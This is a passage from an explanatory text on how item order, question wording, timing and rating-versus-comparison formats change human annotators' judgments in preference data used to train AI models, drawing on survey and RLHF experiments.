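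Controlling for sequence effects requires a separate shuffle for each annotator. If everyone sees the same shuffled list, a tweet that follows a vicious one will look mild to all of them, and adding annotators won't correct the bias. With separate shuffles, the effect becomes random error. If scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and c is 0.2 in the formula for contrast, each score has an extra error of about 4 points, which falls to 2.3 when three annotators' scores are averaged. Few projects collect enough labels per item to make this error negligible.

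Shuffling also leaves the overall mix of items unchanged, and the mix can shift people's standards. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had previously called purple. Annotators who rarely see hateful tweets may similarly start to count milder tweets as hate speech. Where earlier items provide useful context, as in the emotion recordings, shuffling removes it.

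Question order is the hardest order effect to remove by randomizing. If half the annotators in the tweet experiment had started with each question, the full group would have marked about 43 per cent of the tweets as hate speech. Every tweet would have had the same mixture of orders, so comparisons between tweets would be fair. But the 43 per cent would be an average of answers to two different tasks, and changing the mixture would change it. Researchers can keep one question from influencing another by asking each person only one. Reiter and colleagues included the equivalent for language models, asking about hate speech and offensive language in independent calls. With people, this requires a second group of annotators to read the same tweets, and researchers still have to decide whether they want judgments of hate speech from people who have also been thinking about offensive language.

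## Whether instructions and framing change the answer

Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that changing a question's wording can change people's answers a lot, even when the meaning seems to stay the same.

### "Forbid" and "allow"

In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether public speeches against democracy should be allowed, and others whether such speeches should be forbidden. According to *Positive vs. Negative*, a study of question wording on websites that match voters to parties, 75 per cent would not allow the speeches but only 54 per cent would forbid them. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the report of the Many Labs project, gives the figures as 62 and 46 per cent. Both pairs could come from the same results if about 15 to 17 per cent of people had no opinion and the first pair leaves them out.

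Many Labs repeated the experiment in its 36 samples and found a larger effect than Rugg had. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) note in *Lack of replication or generalization* that the samples came from ten countries and used seven languages. The size of the effect depends heavily on the topic, though, and some researchers have found no effect for some questions.

The usual explanation is that people in the middle say no to both questions. Going by the higher figures, 54 per cent of people disliked the speeches enough to forbid them, 25 per cent liked them enough to allow them, and the remaining 21 per cent would do neither. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing*, proposed that people in this last group don't much care, and the results of a postal survey of 720 adults in a West German city fit that proposal. To someone with a mild opinion, "yes, forbid it" and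 "yes, allow it" both sound too strong.

On this account, the choice between "forbid" and "allow" changes where people draw the line between yes and no, but not what they think of the speeches. Holleman (1999) tested this by correlating answers to the two kinds of question, first on environmental issues and then on ethnic groups. If both questions measure the same attitude, people who are keener than others to forbid something should also be more reluctant to allow it, once random error is removed. Holleman concluded that the attitude was the same and that people translated it into yes or no differently depending on the verb.

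An annotation project could run into the same problem if it asked whether an AI answer "should be allowed" or "should be forbidden". Annotators would tend to reject borderline answers under the first wording and accept them under the second. The choice of wording might hardly change how the answers rank from worst to best, but it could greatly change the share judged unacceptable.

The choice of verb may also affect how people respond to arguments. In three experiments reported in *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 people read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. Those asked about forbidding moved further from their original attitude than those asked about allowing, and they judged arguments for and against their own side more evenly. Instructions that explain a policy before asking annotators to apply it could therefore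 affect their opinion of the policy as well as how strictly they apply it.

The same word can change answers in some countries but not in others. In 1974, 65.8 per cent of Americans said a person should be "allowed to speak" against churches and religion, and 71.7 per cent said he should be "allowed the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The word "freedom" raised approval in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. The researchers attribute this to differences in how much each country values freedom. If annotators in several countries were asked whether an AI answer respects the user's freedom, part of any difference between countries could come from the word "freedom".

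### Three questions about the same two paths

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of a pairwise comparison changes which option people choose. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long. The driver loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, and hitting a sheep loses 50 and ends the trip.

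There are two sensible ways to judge an unfinished trip. Partial return is the number of points the van has collected so far. Regret is the number of points the driver has thrown away compared with the best possible route:

regret = best total from the start − (points so far + best total from here)

Suppose the destination is five moves away and the first three are over brick. Path A goes straight across the brick, while path B goes three squares in the opposite direction on ordinary road.

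| | Points so far | Best possible from here | Total | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path A | −6 | 48 | 42 | 0 |
| Path B | −3 | 39 | 36 | 6 |

Path B has the higher partial return, but path A has the lower regret, because the van on path B still has to come back and cross the brick. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose B 95 per cent of the time if they judged by partial return, and A more than 99 per cent of the time if they judged by regret. Reward models for tasks with many steps usually assume partial return, as Christiano and colleagues' model did, so a model trained on choices of path A could learn to reward driving over brick.

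Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three questions. The neutral one was "Which path do you prefer?" "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to favour partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to favour regret. After excluding 33 of the 60 people they recruited for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, the researchers had nine people in each group, who judged 50 pairs each.

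Asking about immediate outcomes significantly raised the share of choices that matched partial return, from 54.8 per cent under the neutral question to 65.2 per cent. Asking about decision-making did not significantly change the share that matched regret, which was 69.9 per cent under the neutral question and 68.7 per cent under the new one. People who were asked only what they preferred already chose mostly by regret, so that share had less room to rise.

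In two other experiments, the researchers went further than rewording the question. In one, they taught people to calculate partial return or regret and to choose by it. In the other, they displayed the relevant scores next to each path, without telling people to use them. The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule, first in the comparison group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence:

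| | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Scores on screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |

Rewording the question had about half the effect of training for partial return, and no effect for regret. But the trained groups also got a new question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the new wording may explain part of the training effect. A more direct question might have worked better than the one about "immediate outcomes", because people could take that phrase to include the van's position at the end of the path. People who saw that question still tended to favour paths that left the van in a good position.

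Each group also had only nine people. The statistical tests treat the roughly 430 usable answers in each group as independent, but one person who interpreted the question unusually could shift the group's figure by several points.

A follow-up experiment shows that the effect of a question's wording is hard to predict. The researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could have a bad result. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge by where the van ended up as well as by the points collected. The question did not significantly move people towards that rule, but it did move them towards regret. In the same experiment, the share of choices that matched regret fell from 65.9 to 61.2 per cent with the question about decision-making, which was meant to favour regret, though this drop could be due to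 chance.

### The annotator's own view or a rule

Instructions also tell annotators whose standards to use. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which encourages annotators to give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them all to apply one belief. The paper illustrates the contrast with an experiment on labelling hate speech. In a hypothetical case, an annotator who sees two friends jokingly use a slur about themselves might correctly label it "not hateful" when asked for her own view and "hateful" under a rule that every slur counts as hate speech.

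When a project asks annotators for their own views, disagreement is part of what it is meant to measure, but when it gives them a rule, disagreement means that someone has misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. A detailed rule should therefore raise agreement, but this isn't evidence that annotators' opinions have converged. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should choose one approach and say which, because mixing them produces data that suit neither purpose. An instruction to pick the "more helpful" answer, with a few lines on what "helpful" means, can easily produce such a mixture.

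The driving experiments show that people will follow a rule they only partly agree with. After training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked how often people agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return. Yet both groups followed their rule in about 75 per cent of choices, so the choices alone would not have revealed the difference in agreement.

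### Knowing that the answer will train an AI

Instructions may also mention what the answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five studies in which people played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything, but people still often turn down offers of less than 30 per cent of the money.

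The researchers told some players that an AI would learn from their decisions. These players insisted on a fair share more often than the others, even though it cost them money. The researchers had not asked players for their reasons, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account by their university, WashU. Some players may have wanted to teach the AI to be fair. Kool suggests that others may have followed their natural urge to reject a stingy offer.

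If people were trying to teach fairness, they were deciding whether an AI should take the dollar, which can have a different answer from whether they would take it themselves. Annotators face a similar choice between the reply they would like to receive and the reply they think an AI should give everyone. Someone with back pain might enjoy being told to skip her exercises, but not want a chatbot to give millions of people that advice. Companies that train models may well prefer judgments about what an AI should tell everyone, but they should then not treat those judgments as a record of what users enjoy.

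In experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each, playing for $1 to $6, those who had trained the AI kept rejecting unfair offers even after the researchers told them that the training was over, WashU reports. Both groups faced the same question by then, so a difference in the question cannot explain this behaviour. The lasting effect also makes it harder to compare the two instructions in the same people, because those who get the training instruction first may carry its effect into the second half.

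### Picking the better answer or rejecting the worse one

Asking annotators which of two answers is better should reveal the same preference as asking which to reject. If 60 per cent of one group choose answer A, about 40 per cent of a similar group should reject it. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued that people look for strengths when choosing and weaknesses when rejecting. If so, an answer with a brilliant explanation and one serious mistake could be both chosen and rejected more often than a plain, adequate answer.

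*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* cites several studies in which people gave bad features more weight when rejecting options than when choosing them. It also cites evidence that rejecting makes people think more carefully. But Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) did not reproduce Shafir's original result in *Many Labs 2*, a second large replication project. So a company that switched its annotators from choosing to rejecting would have little basis for predicting which answers would do better.

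### Confident answers

The wording of the AI answer has a better documented effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to vary how language models responded to the same kinds of request. Some instructions told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and others asked for simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers, and another marked errors. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

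Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. Their bias was even clearer with cautious answers, which they thought contained more factual errors than ordinary answers. The researchers counted fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. These comparisons exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. The researchers knew what they were testing and admit that their checks are not strictly unbiased, but it would take a large bias to reverse whether cautious or ordinary answers had more errors.

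The question was whether the answer contained a factual error. The hidden instruction set the answer's tone, so its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Trusting a confident speaker can be reasonable in everyday life, where people who hedge often know less.

Answers that sounded more confident also tended to score higher for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This figure is harder to interpret, because better answers may sound more confident and a reader may reasonably prefer an answer that gets to the point. The preference is a distortion only to the extent that it rests on mistaken trust, and the correlation does not show how much of it does.

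More careful instructions might not have solved the problem. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that the model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant, but no more likely to be false. Crowdworkers still rated them as less accurate, even though the instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression influenced this judgment, though the crowdworkers did not mark the misplaced answers down for repetition or formatting.

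### Telling a distortion from a different question

When new wording changes annotators' answers, the change is a distortion unless the wording gives them a reason to answer differently and they change their answers for that reason. Researchers can test this by predicting which items the reason applies to and checking whether answers change only on those items.

Suppose a company changes its question from "which answer is more accurate?" to "which answer is kinder?" Before the test, independent judges sort the pairs into two kinds. In matched pairs, the same answer is both more accurate and kinder. In conflicting pairs, the more accurate answer is the less kind one. Annotators then judge every pair twice. Some get the same question both times, which shows how often people change their minds anyway, and the others get one question and then the other. The results might look like this:

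| Share of choices that change | Same question twice | New question, understood correctly | New question, distorting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched pairs | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Conflicting pairs | 25% | 70% | 45% |

In the middle column, the new question changes choices only where accuracy and kindness conflict, and nearly all the extra changes should be towards the kinder answer. In the last column, it adds 20 points to both rows, so annotators are switching even on pairs where they have no reason to, perhaps because the new wording confuses them or makes them hurry. Real results could well show both patterns.

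The driving task suits this test because the researchers can calculate in advance where partial return and regret disagree. A question about immediate outcomes should change choices between paths like A and B above, but not between two paths where one is better on both measures. When annotators judge factual errors, tone is never relevant, so any consistent effect of a confident style is a distortion. "Forbid" and "allow" are harder to classify. If people take "allow" to mean "approve of", someone can decline both to forbid something and to allow it without contradicting herself. Adding an option such as "neither encourage nor ban" would show how many people hold that position.

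Researchers can also show people both wordings and ask whether their answers should match. A person who read "200 people will be saved" in the disease problem as "at least 200" could explain why her answers differed, and so could an annotator who took the milder reactor request in PluriHarms for an engineering question. But the people in Wu's experiment who defended an answer they had rejected also gave fluent reasons, so a prediction made before the test is better evidence than an explanation given afterward.

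## Whether timing changes the answer

Even when the items, order and wording stay the same, the timing of a judgment can vary in four ways: how fast an answer appears on the screen, whether people judge it before or after seeing its consequences, how long they have to decide, and how long they have already been working.

### How fast the answer appears

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured what happens when the same text appears all at once. Their data come from compar:IA, a French Ministry of Culture website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for one or declare a tie. In March 2026 the site began storing answers to save money. If a model had recently answered the same prompt, the site randomly showed the visitor either a new answer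 or a stored one from that model.

The programmers wanted stored answers to look like streamed ones, so their code released the text in about fifteen pieces with short pauses between them. A bug shortened the pauses further. The median stored answer took 0.3 seconds to appear in full on its side of the screen, while the median new answer to the same set of prompts took 4.3 seconds.

In the 474 votes that picked a winner between a stored answer and a new one, the stored answer won 22 per cent of the time. But stored answers came somewhat more often from smaller models, which may write worse answers. Chen and colleagues therefore compared votes on the same prompt and adjusted for the pair of models and the week. In this comparison, appearing at once lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 17 to 34), so an answer that would otherwise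 win half its votes would win about a quarter. If a tie counts as half a win, the drop is 15.9 points.

The researchers also found 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when shown all at once. On average, a text won 57 per cent of these votes when it streamed and 29 per cent when it appeared at once. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the shift is about 1.2, compared with at most 0.13 for the position effect in HelpSteer2-Preference. This comparison is not fully random, because a text had to appear as a new answer before the site could show it again. However, the median gap between the two appearances was under an hour, and the estimate is close to the one from the random draw.

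Visitors could attach labels to their votes. When a text appeared all at once, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect than when the same text streamed. They gave reasons about the content for a difference the content cannot explain, as did the people who defended a swapped answer in Wu's experiment.

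Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people may give credit for work they can see. In earlier experiments by Buell and Norton, users of a mock travel site valued identical search results more if they had watched the site search. The second is that text may be easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace, whereas people may skim a block that appears all at once or take it for a stock reply. To test these explanations, the researchers suggest telling half the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. The penalty should shrink if people are rewarding effort, and persist if streamed text is easier to read.

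Other explanations fit less well. Removing prompts whose answers go out of date, such as a request for today's date, left the penalty at 24.7 points. Part of the effect probably arose because a stored answer looked worse beside one that was visibly still being written. New answers shown beside other new answers got a thumbs-up 5.6 per cent of the time. Compared with that, the rate for stored answers was 3.0 points lower beside a new answer and still 1.4 points lower beside another stored answer.

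If people reward visible effort, they might prefer an answer that takes longer to write. Slow answers are often longer or come from strong models that reason first, so to separate the wait from these factors, Chen and colleagues looked at days when a provider was busy and its models were slower than usual for the same amount of text. Across about 80,000 votes, they detected no effect of the wait on which answer people preferred. The 95 per cent interval for a doubling of the wait runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, which rules out a large benefit but not a moderate loss. Doubling the wait did reduce the share of visitors who asked a follow-up question by about 1.3 points, from 23.1 per cent. Votes only compare the two answers, so they don't capture this effect when both are slow.

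A laboratory experiment found that longer delays raised some of the ratings people gave a chatbot's replies. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people complete three tasks with the chatbot, which paused for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply. The text then always streamed at the same speed. On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2-second pauses, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9. The other five ratings, including trust and clarity, did not change significantly, and neither did the way people used the chatbot. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

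With seven ratings to test, there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that at least one will reach the usual significance threshold by luck. The usefulness result (p = 0.028) is therefore weak evidence, while the thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007) is stronger. Neither contradicts the French data, because the delays were different. Tan and colleagues lengthened the silence before the first word, whereas busy providers lengthened the total time to the last word, and the storage fault removed streaming.

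The arena result may not carry over to harder questions. The random draw applied only to prompts that people had repeated, and answers to the ten most common prompts made up 62 per cent of those eligible. Many of the prompts were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. Two models may answer these equally well, so that delivery is the most noticeable difference. However, the estimated penalty was larger for answers of over 1,500 characters (48 points) than for those under 300 (19 points), although the trend with length could be due to chance. An annotation project can avoid differences in delivery by showing both finished answers at the same time.

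### Before and after the outcome

An annotator who rates advice about back pain right after reading it is partly predicting whether it will work. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings that people gave before and after they knew the outcome. Two hundred people shopped with a chatbot's help, each with a requirement such as a screen with 8K resolution. They saw a list of products whose features were hidden, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, of their long-term satisfaction, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

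Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given immediately after the conversation, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model playing the shopper supplied the training ratings for both, so the 200 participants only judged the finished chatbots. In the last column of the table, a decision scores −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

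| Chatbot's training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate | Value of the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

People rated the two chatbots equally good at first, but more than a full point apart after the outcome. The second chatbot's ratings stayed stable, which suggests that people do not lower their scores merely because they are asked again. For the first chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the immediate ratings and how well people had done.

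Both ratings concern how well the chatbot served the shopper, but the later one rests on better information. The first depends on a guess about the purchase, based mostly on information from the chatbot. In one simulated conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. A shopper who lowers her rating after learning this is correcting a mistake, and she would have given the lower rating at first had she known. An annotator who picks one answer when asked which is more accurate, and another when asked which is kinder, has no such reason to withdraw her first choice.

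Later feedback can still mislead when luck affects the outcome. Suppose one exercise relieves back pain in 70 per cent of people and another in 50 per cent, and a different person tries each. In 35 per cent of such pairs, only the better exercise will work (0.7 × 0.5), and in 15 per cent, only the worse one will (0.3 × 0.5). So when the two outcomes differ, the worse exercise will seem better 30 per cent of the time. Feedback from many people would correct this. The shopping experiment largely avoided the problem, because a product either had the required feature or did not. But the experiment was also artificial, because the researchers assigned the requirements.

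Some benefits may be hard to notice even after people receive them. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with an AI. For the first brief, about half had a writing aid that made them specify their goal and reader, then break the task into parts, before the AI wrote a draft. A language model scored their briefs 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale than the other group's. Human raters, who judged a sample of 107 briefs from both tasks, found a larger advantage of 0.44 on the first task. Yet people who used the aid rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale.

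The lower rating may be reasonable. People with the aid wrote slightly better first briefs, but they spent 28 minutes on them, against 16 for the others, and reported more mental effort. Some of the benefit came later, though. Neither group had the aid for the second brief, yet the people who had used it before wrote slightly better briefs (by 0.07 points, as scored by the language model) and gave the AI clearer instructions. Kewenig and colleagues asked about helpfulness only once, after the first brief, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have rated the AI higher later. Repeating the question after the second brief, and again after people had seen their scores, would have tested this.

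Ratings given straight after a conversation may also reflect how pleasant it was. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people rated an assistant instructed to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the same model without those instructions. In a separate test in which a simulated user pushed back, the instructed assistant answered accurately 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the other. However, people who got feedback on their emails from the more accurate assistant did not write measurably better emails, so there may have been no hidden benefit for a later rating to reflect.

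### Time to decide

Psychologists often describe a choice as a running tally of evidence, an idea known as the drift-diffusion model. The tally starts at zero. Each thing the annotator notices moves it up towards answer A or down towards answer B, and she chooses when it reaches a threshold, +a for A or −a for B. The stronger her preference for A, the faster the tally drifts upwards on average, but random noise can still carry it to the wrong threshold. With r as the drift, the version in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives

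P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

average decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r

where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1 as ar grows. When r is zero, the average time is a². The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward gap of 2ar. The gap therefore depends on how strongly the annotator prefers A and also on how much evidence she waits for.

Suppose a careful annotator has a threshold of 1, a hurried one has a threshold of 0.5, and one unit of time is ten seconds:

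| Strength of preference (r) | Careful: chooses A | Careful: average time | Hurried: chooses A | Hurried: average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 s | 50% | 2.5 s |
| 0.5 | 73% | 9.2 s | 62% | 2.4 s |
| 1 | 88% | 7.6 s | 73% | 2.3 s |
| 2 | 98% | 4.8 s | 88% | 1.9 s |
| 4 | 99.97% | 2.5 s | 98% | 1.2 s |

If time pressure makes people lower their decision threshold, their choices will move towards an even split. Halving the threshold halves every gap on the Bradley-Terry scale, so a reward model trained on hurried choices would learn the right order but estimate every preference as half as strong. On this account, a deadline alone could not make most annotators switch from A to B.

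A deadline could also change what annotators read. Two 300-word answers take about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so an annotator with thirty seconds has to judge by length, layout or the opening lines. If answer A is better because of a warning in its last paragraph, she may consistently prefer B, and adding annotators under the same deadline would not correct the error. Researchers could distinguish the two effects by randomly assigning deadlines. A lower threshold should weaken preferences on all pairs, while skipped text should reverse them mainly on pairs where the important difference comes late.

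The time people take can also add information that their choices leave out. In the table, careful annotators choose A 98 per cent of the time when r is 2 and almost always when it is 4. A hundred choices would barely distinguish these preferences, but the average time falls from 4.8 to 2.5 seconds. With a threshold of 1, the model implies

r = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / average decision time

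When r is 2, for example, the shares are 98.2 and 1.8 per cent and the average time is 0.482 units. Dividing the difference between the shares, 0.964, by the average time gives 2, the value of r. Sawarni and colleagues show that, for simple reward models, the error of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows far more slowly.

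They tested the method on AI-generated images, using an automatic scorer in place of people's true preferences. It recovered the scores more accurately than using choices alone. But they had simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model, so the test shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, not whether they do. The graduate students in Feng and colleagues' study did take longer over close pairs of answers, as the model predicts.

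But the students probably spent most of their time reading. To use response times, a researcher has to subtract the time people need to take in the options, and Sawarni and colleagues note that this time may depend on the text. If reading time varies by a minute from one pair to the next, it will hide a difference of a few seconds in deciding. A quick click can also mean that the annotator did not read either answer. Response times should therefore be more useful for images or short video clips, which people can view in seconds, than for long answers.

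### Hours into the task

During a long task, annotators may get tired, or their standards may shift. Fatigue should make their answers more random. Suppose an annotator gives her usual label for an item 90 per cent of the time in the first hour, but only 75 per cent of the time by the third. Two of her first-hour labels for that item will agree 82 per cent of the time, while a label from the first hour and one from the third will agree 70 per cent of the time. If fatigue is the cause, as many labels should change in one direction as in the other, but if her standards have shifted, most changes should go the same way.

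Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, checked for drift with hidden repeats. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers they came from. In each of two batches, 40 sentences from early in an annotator's list came back later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label 76 per cent of the time (about 61 of 80 repeats) and the other 84 per cent (about 67).

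These rates are higher than the 68 per cent for chatbot answers after three days, but the comparison makes them look better than they are. The first annotator called about 80 per cent of the sentences from 2026 legitimate, and someone who assigned labels at random in those proportions would match herself at least 64 per cent of the time. In a later session both annotators kept 80 per cent of their labels, so there is no clear sign that they became less consistent as the work went on.

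The repeats are a weaker test for drift and could easily miss a moderate one. Zamaraeva and colleagues report that few labels changed into or out of "annoying", but the first annotator changed only about 19 labels. Even if all of these had been changes between "annoying" and "legitimate", at least 15 would have to go in the same direction before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Judging by the overall rates, the annotators' standards may have moved in opposite directions. The first annotator, who reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase, found 11.5 per cent of the 2026 sentences annoying in the main task and 17.9 per cent in the later session. The second annotator's rate fell from 8.3 to 5.0 per cent, although it had risen between the two batches of the main task. Both later figures come from only about 180 sentences, and the later session also included sentences from AI-written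 papers, which may have affected how the others sounded.

Zamaraeva and colleagues mixed sentences from 2019 and 2026 in random order so that any change in the annotators' standards would affect both years about equally. If the annotators had labelled all the 2019 sentences first, their growing irritation with the phrase would have looked like a decline in the quality of scientific writing. The researchers were mainly interested in the recent sentences, but they kept some from 2019 in the second batch because a change in the mix of items can change how readily people apply a label.

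## Whether ratings and pairwise comparisons agree

If an annotator gives answer A 5 out of 7 and answer B 4 out of 7, she appears to prefer A, even if nobody asked her to compare them. Developers can use this inference to turn ratings into pairwise comparisons. But if she saw the two answers together, she might call them equal or pick B.

### Why the two can differ

Coarse scales produce ties. If most answers are good enough for a 5, 6 or 7, and these scores are equally common, two unrelated answers will get the same score a third of the time, even if the annotator could easily say which is better. *PersEvalBench* (2026) shows how such ties affect accuracy when the right choice is known. In each of its 403 pairs of AI answers, only one makes appropriate use of the user's history. AI judges scoring each answer from 1 to 5 gave the better one a higher score in 63.0 per cent of pairs, the same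 score in 35.9 per cent and a lower score in only about 1 per cent. When they compared the answers directly, they were right 89.0 per cent of the time. Breaking the ties by coin toss would raise the accuracy of the ratings to about 81 per cent, still below that of direct comparison.

Differences in how people use scales can also reverse the order of two answers. If a strict annotator rates answer A and a lenient one rates answer B, B may score higher even though both annotators would prefer A. Having the same person rate both answers removes this problem, as long as her standards don't shift between ratings.

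Finally, some differences are easier to notice side by side, like the number of entries in Hsee's music dictionaries. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations, one at a time and in pairs. When two translations from Chinese shared an error, the translators marked it in the same place in both 27 per cent of the time when they saw them separately and 68 per cent when they saw them together. Separate ratings can therefore favour one of two equally flawed translations.

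### How often the formats conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and pairwise comparisons of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. For 500 pairs, 13 crowdworkers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared them, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three people's judgments of each answer or pair into one. They also had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judge about 42,000 pairs in both formats.

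| Result of the two formats | People | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and pairwise comparisons agreed on only about 41 per cent of pairs when people judged them and 42 per cent when GPT-3.5 did. In a smaller test, GPT-4 reached 50 per cent. Most of the conflicts involved a tie, but when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed roughly a third of the time.

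For human annotators, much of this conflict may have nothing to do with format, because different people did the rating and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often a fourth person's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others. It did so 62.7 per cent of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the two formats agree 63.1 per cent of the time, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The two figures are not quite comparable, since a verdict from three people is steadier than a verdict from one, so the format probably had some effect. But the headline figure of 60 per cent inconsistency greatly overstates the effect of format.

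Differences between people can't explain the conflicts in GPT-3.5's judgments, but the order of the options can explain some of them. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the model changed its choice.

The crowdworkers' explanations suggest that those who rated answers and those who compared them sometimes applied different criteria. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with strict rules on length and wording that neither answer fully obeyed. Raters gave the first answer a 4 and the second a 2, mostly citing the rules the second broke. Yet two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, and one explained that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" while the first was boring. The raters had judged each answer against the instructions, but this person judged the answers against each other.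 However, it is hard to predict which qualities a format will favour. According to the paper's abstract, raters rewarded dense answers and comparers preferred accurate ones, which is nearly the reverse of this example.

Pairs on which the two formats conflicted also tended to be closer in quality. When both formats produced a winner, the average gap between the two ratings was 1.58 points if the formats agreed and 1.28 if they did not. Ordinary error would also produce this pattern.

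### Which model looks better

The format can also change the result of an evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of Alpaca's 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people compared the answers directly, Alpaca won 33.9 per cent of the time without a reward model, 39.2 per cent with one trained on ratings and 45.1 per cent with one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model improved on plain Alpaca by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3. The comparison-trained model no longer led, and the 0.7-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

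The order did reverse in a further test with a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The ratings-trained version led by 5.7 points when GPT-3.5 rated the answers and trailed by 3.4 points when it compared them. A developer who trains and tests a model with the same format may therefore see a larger improvement than if they tested it with the other format.

### When the same people do both

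To avoid differences between annotators, Wang and colleagues had each one rate two answers and then compare them. The difference between the two helpfulness ratings correlated with the preference at 0.90. This is probably close to the highest agreement one can expect, because annotators saw both answers together and may have wanted their choice to match the scores they had just given.

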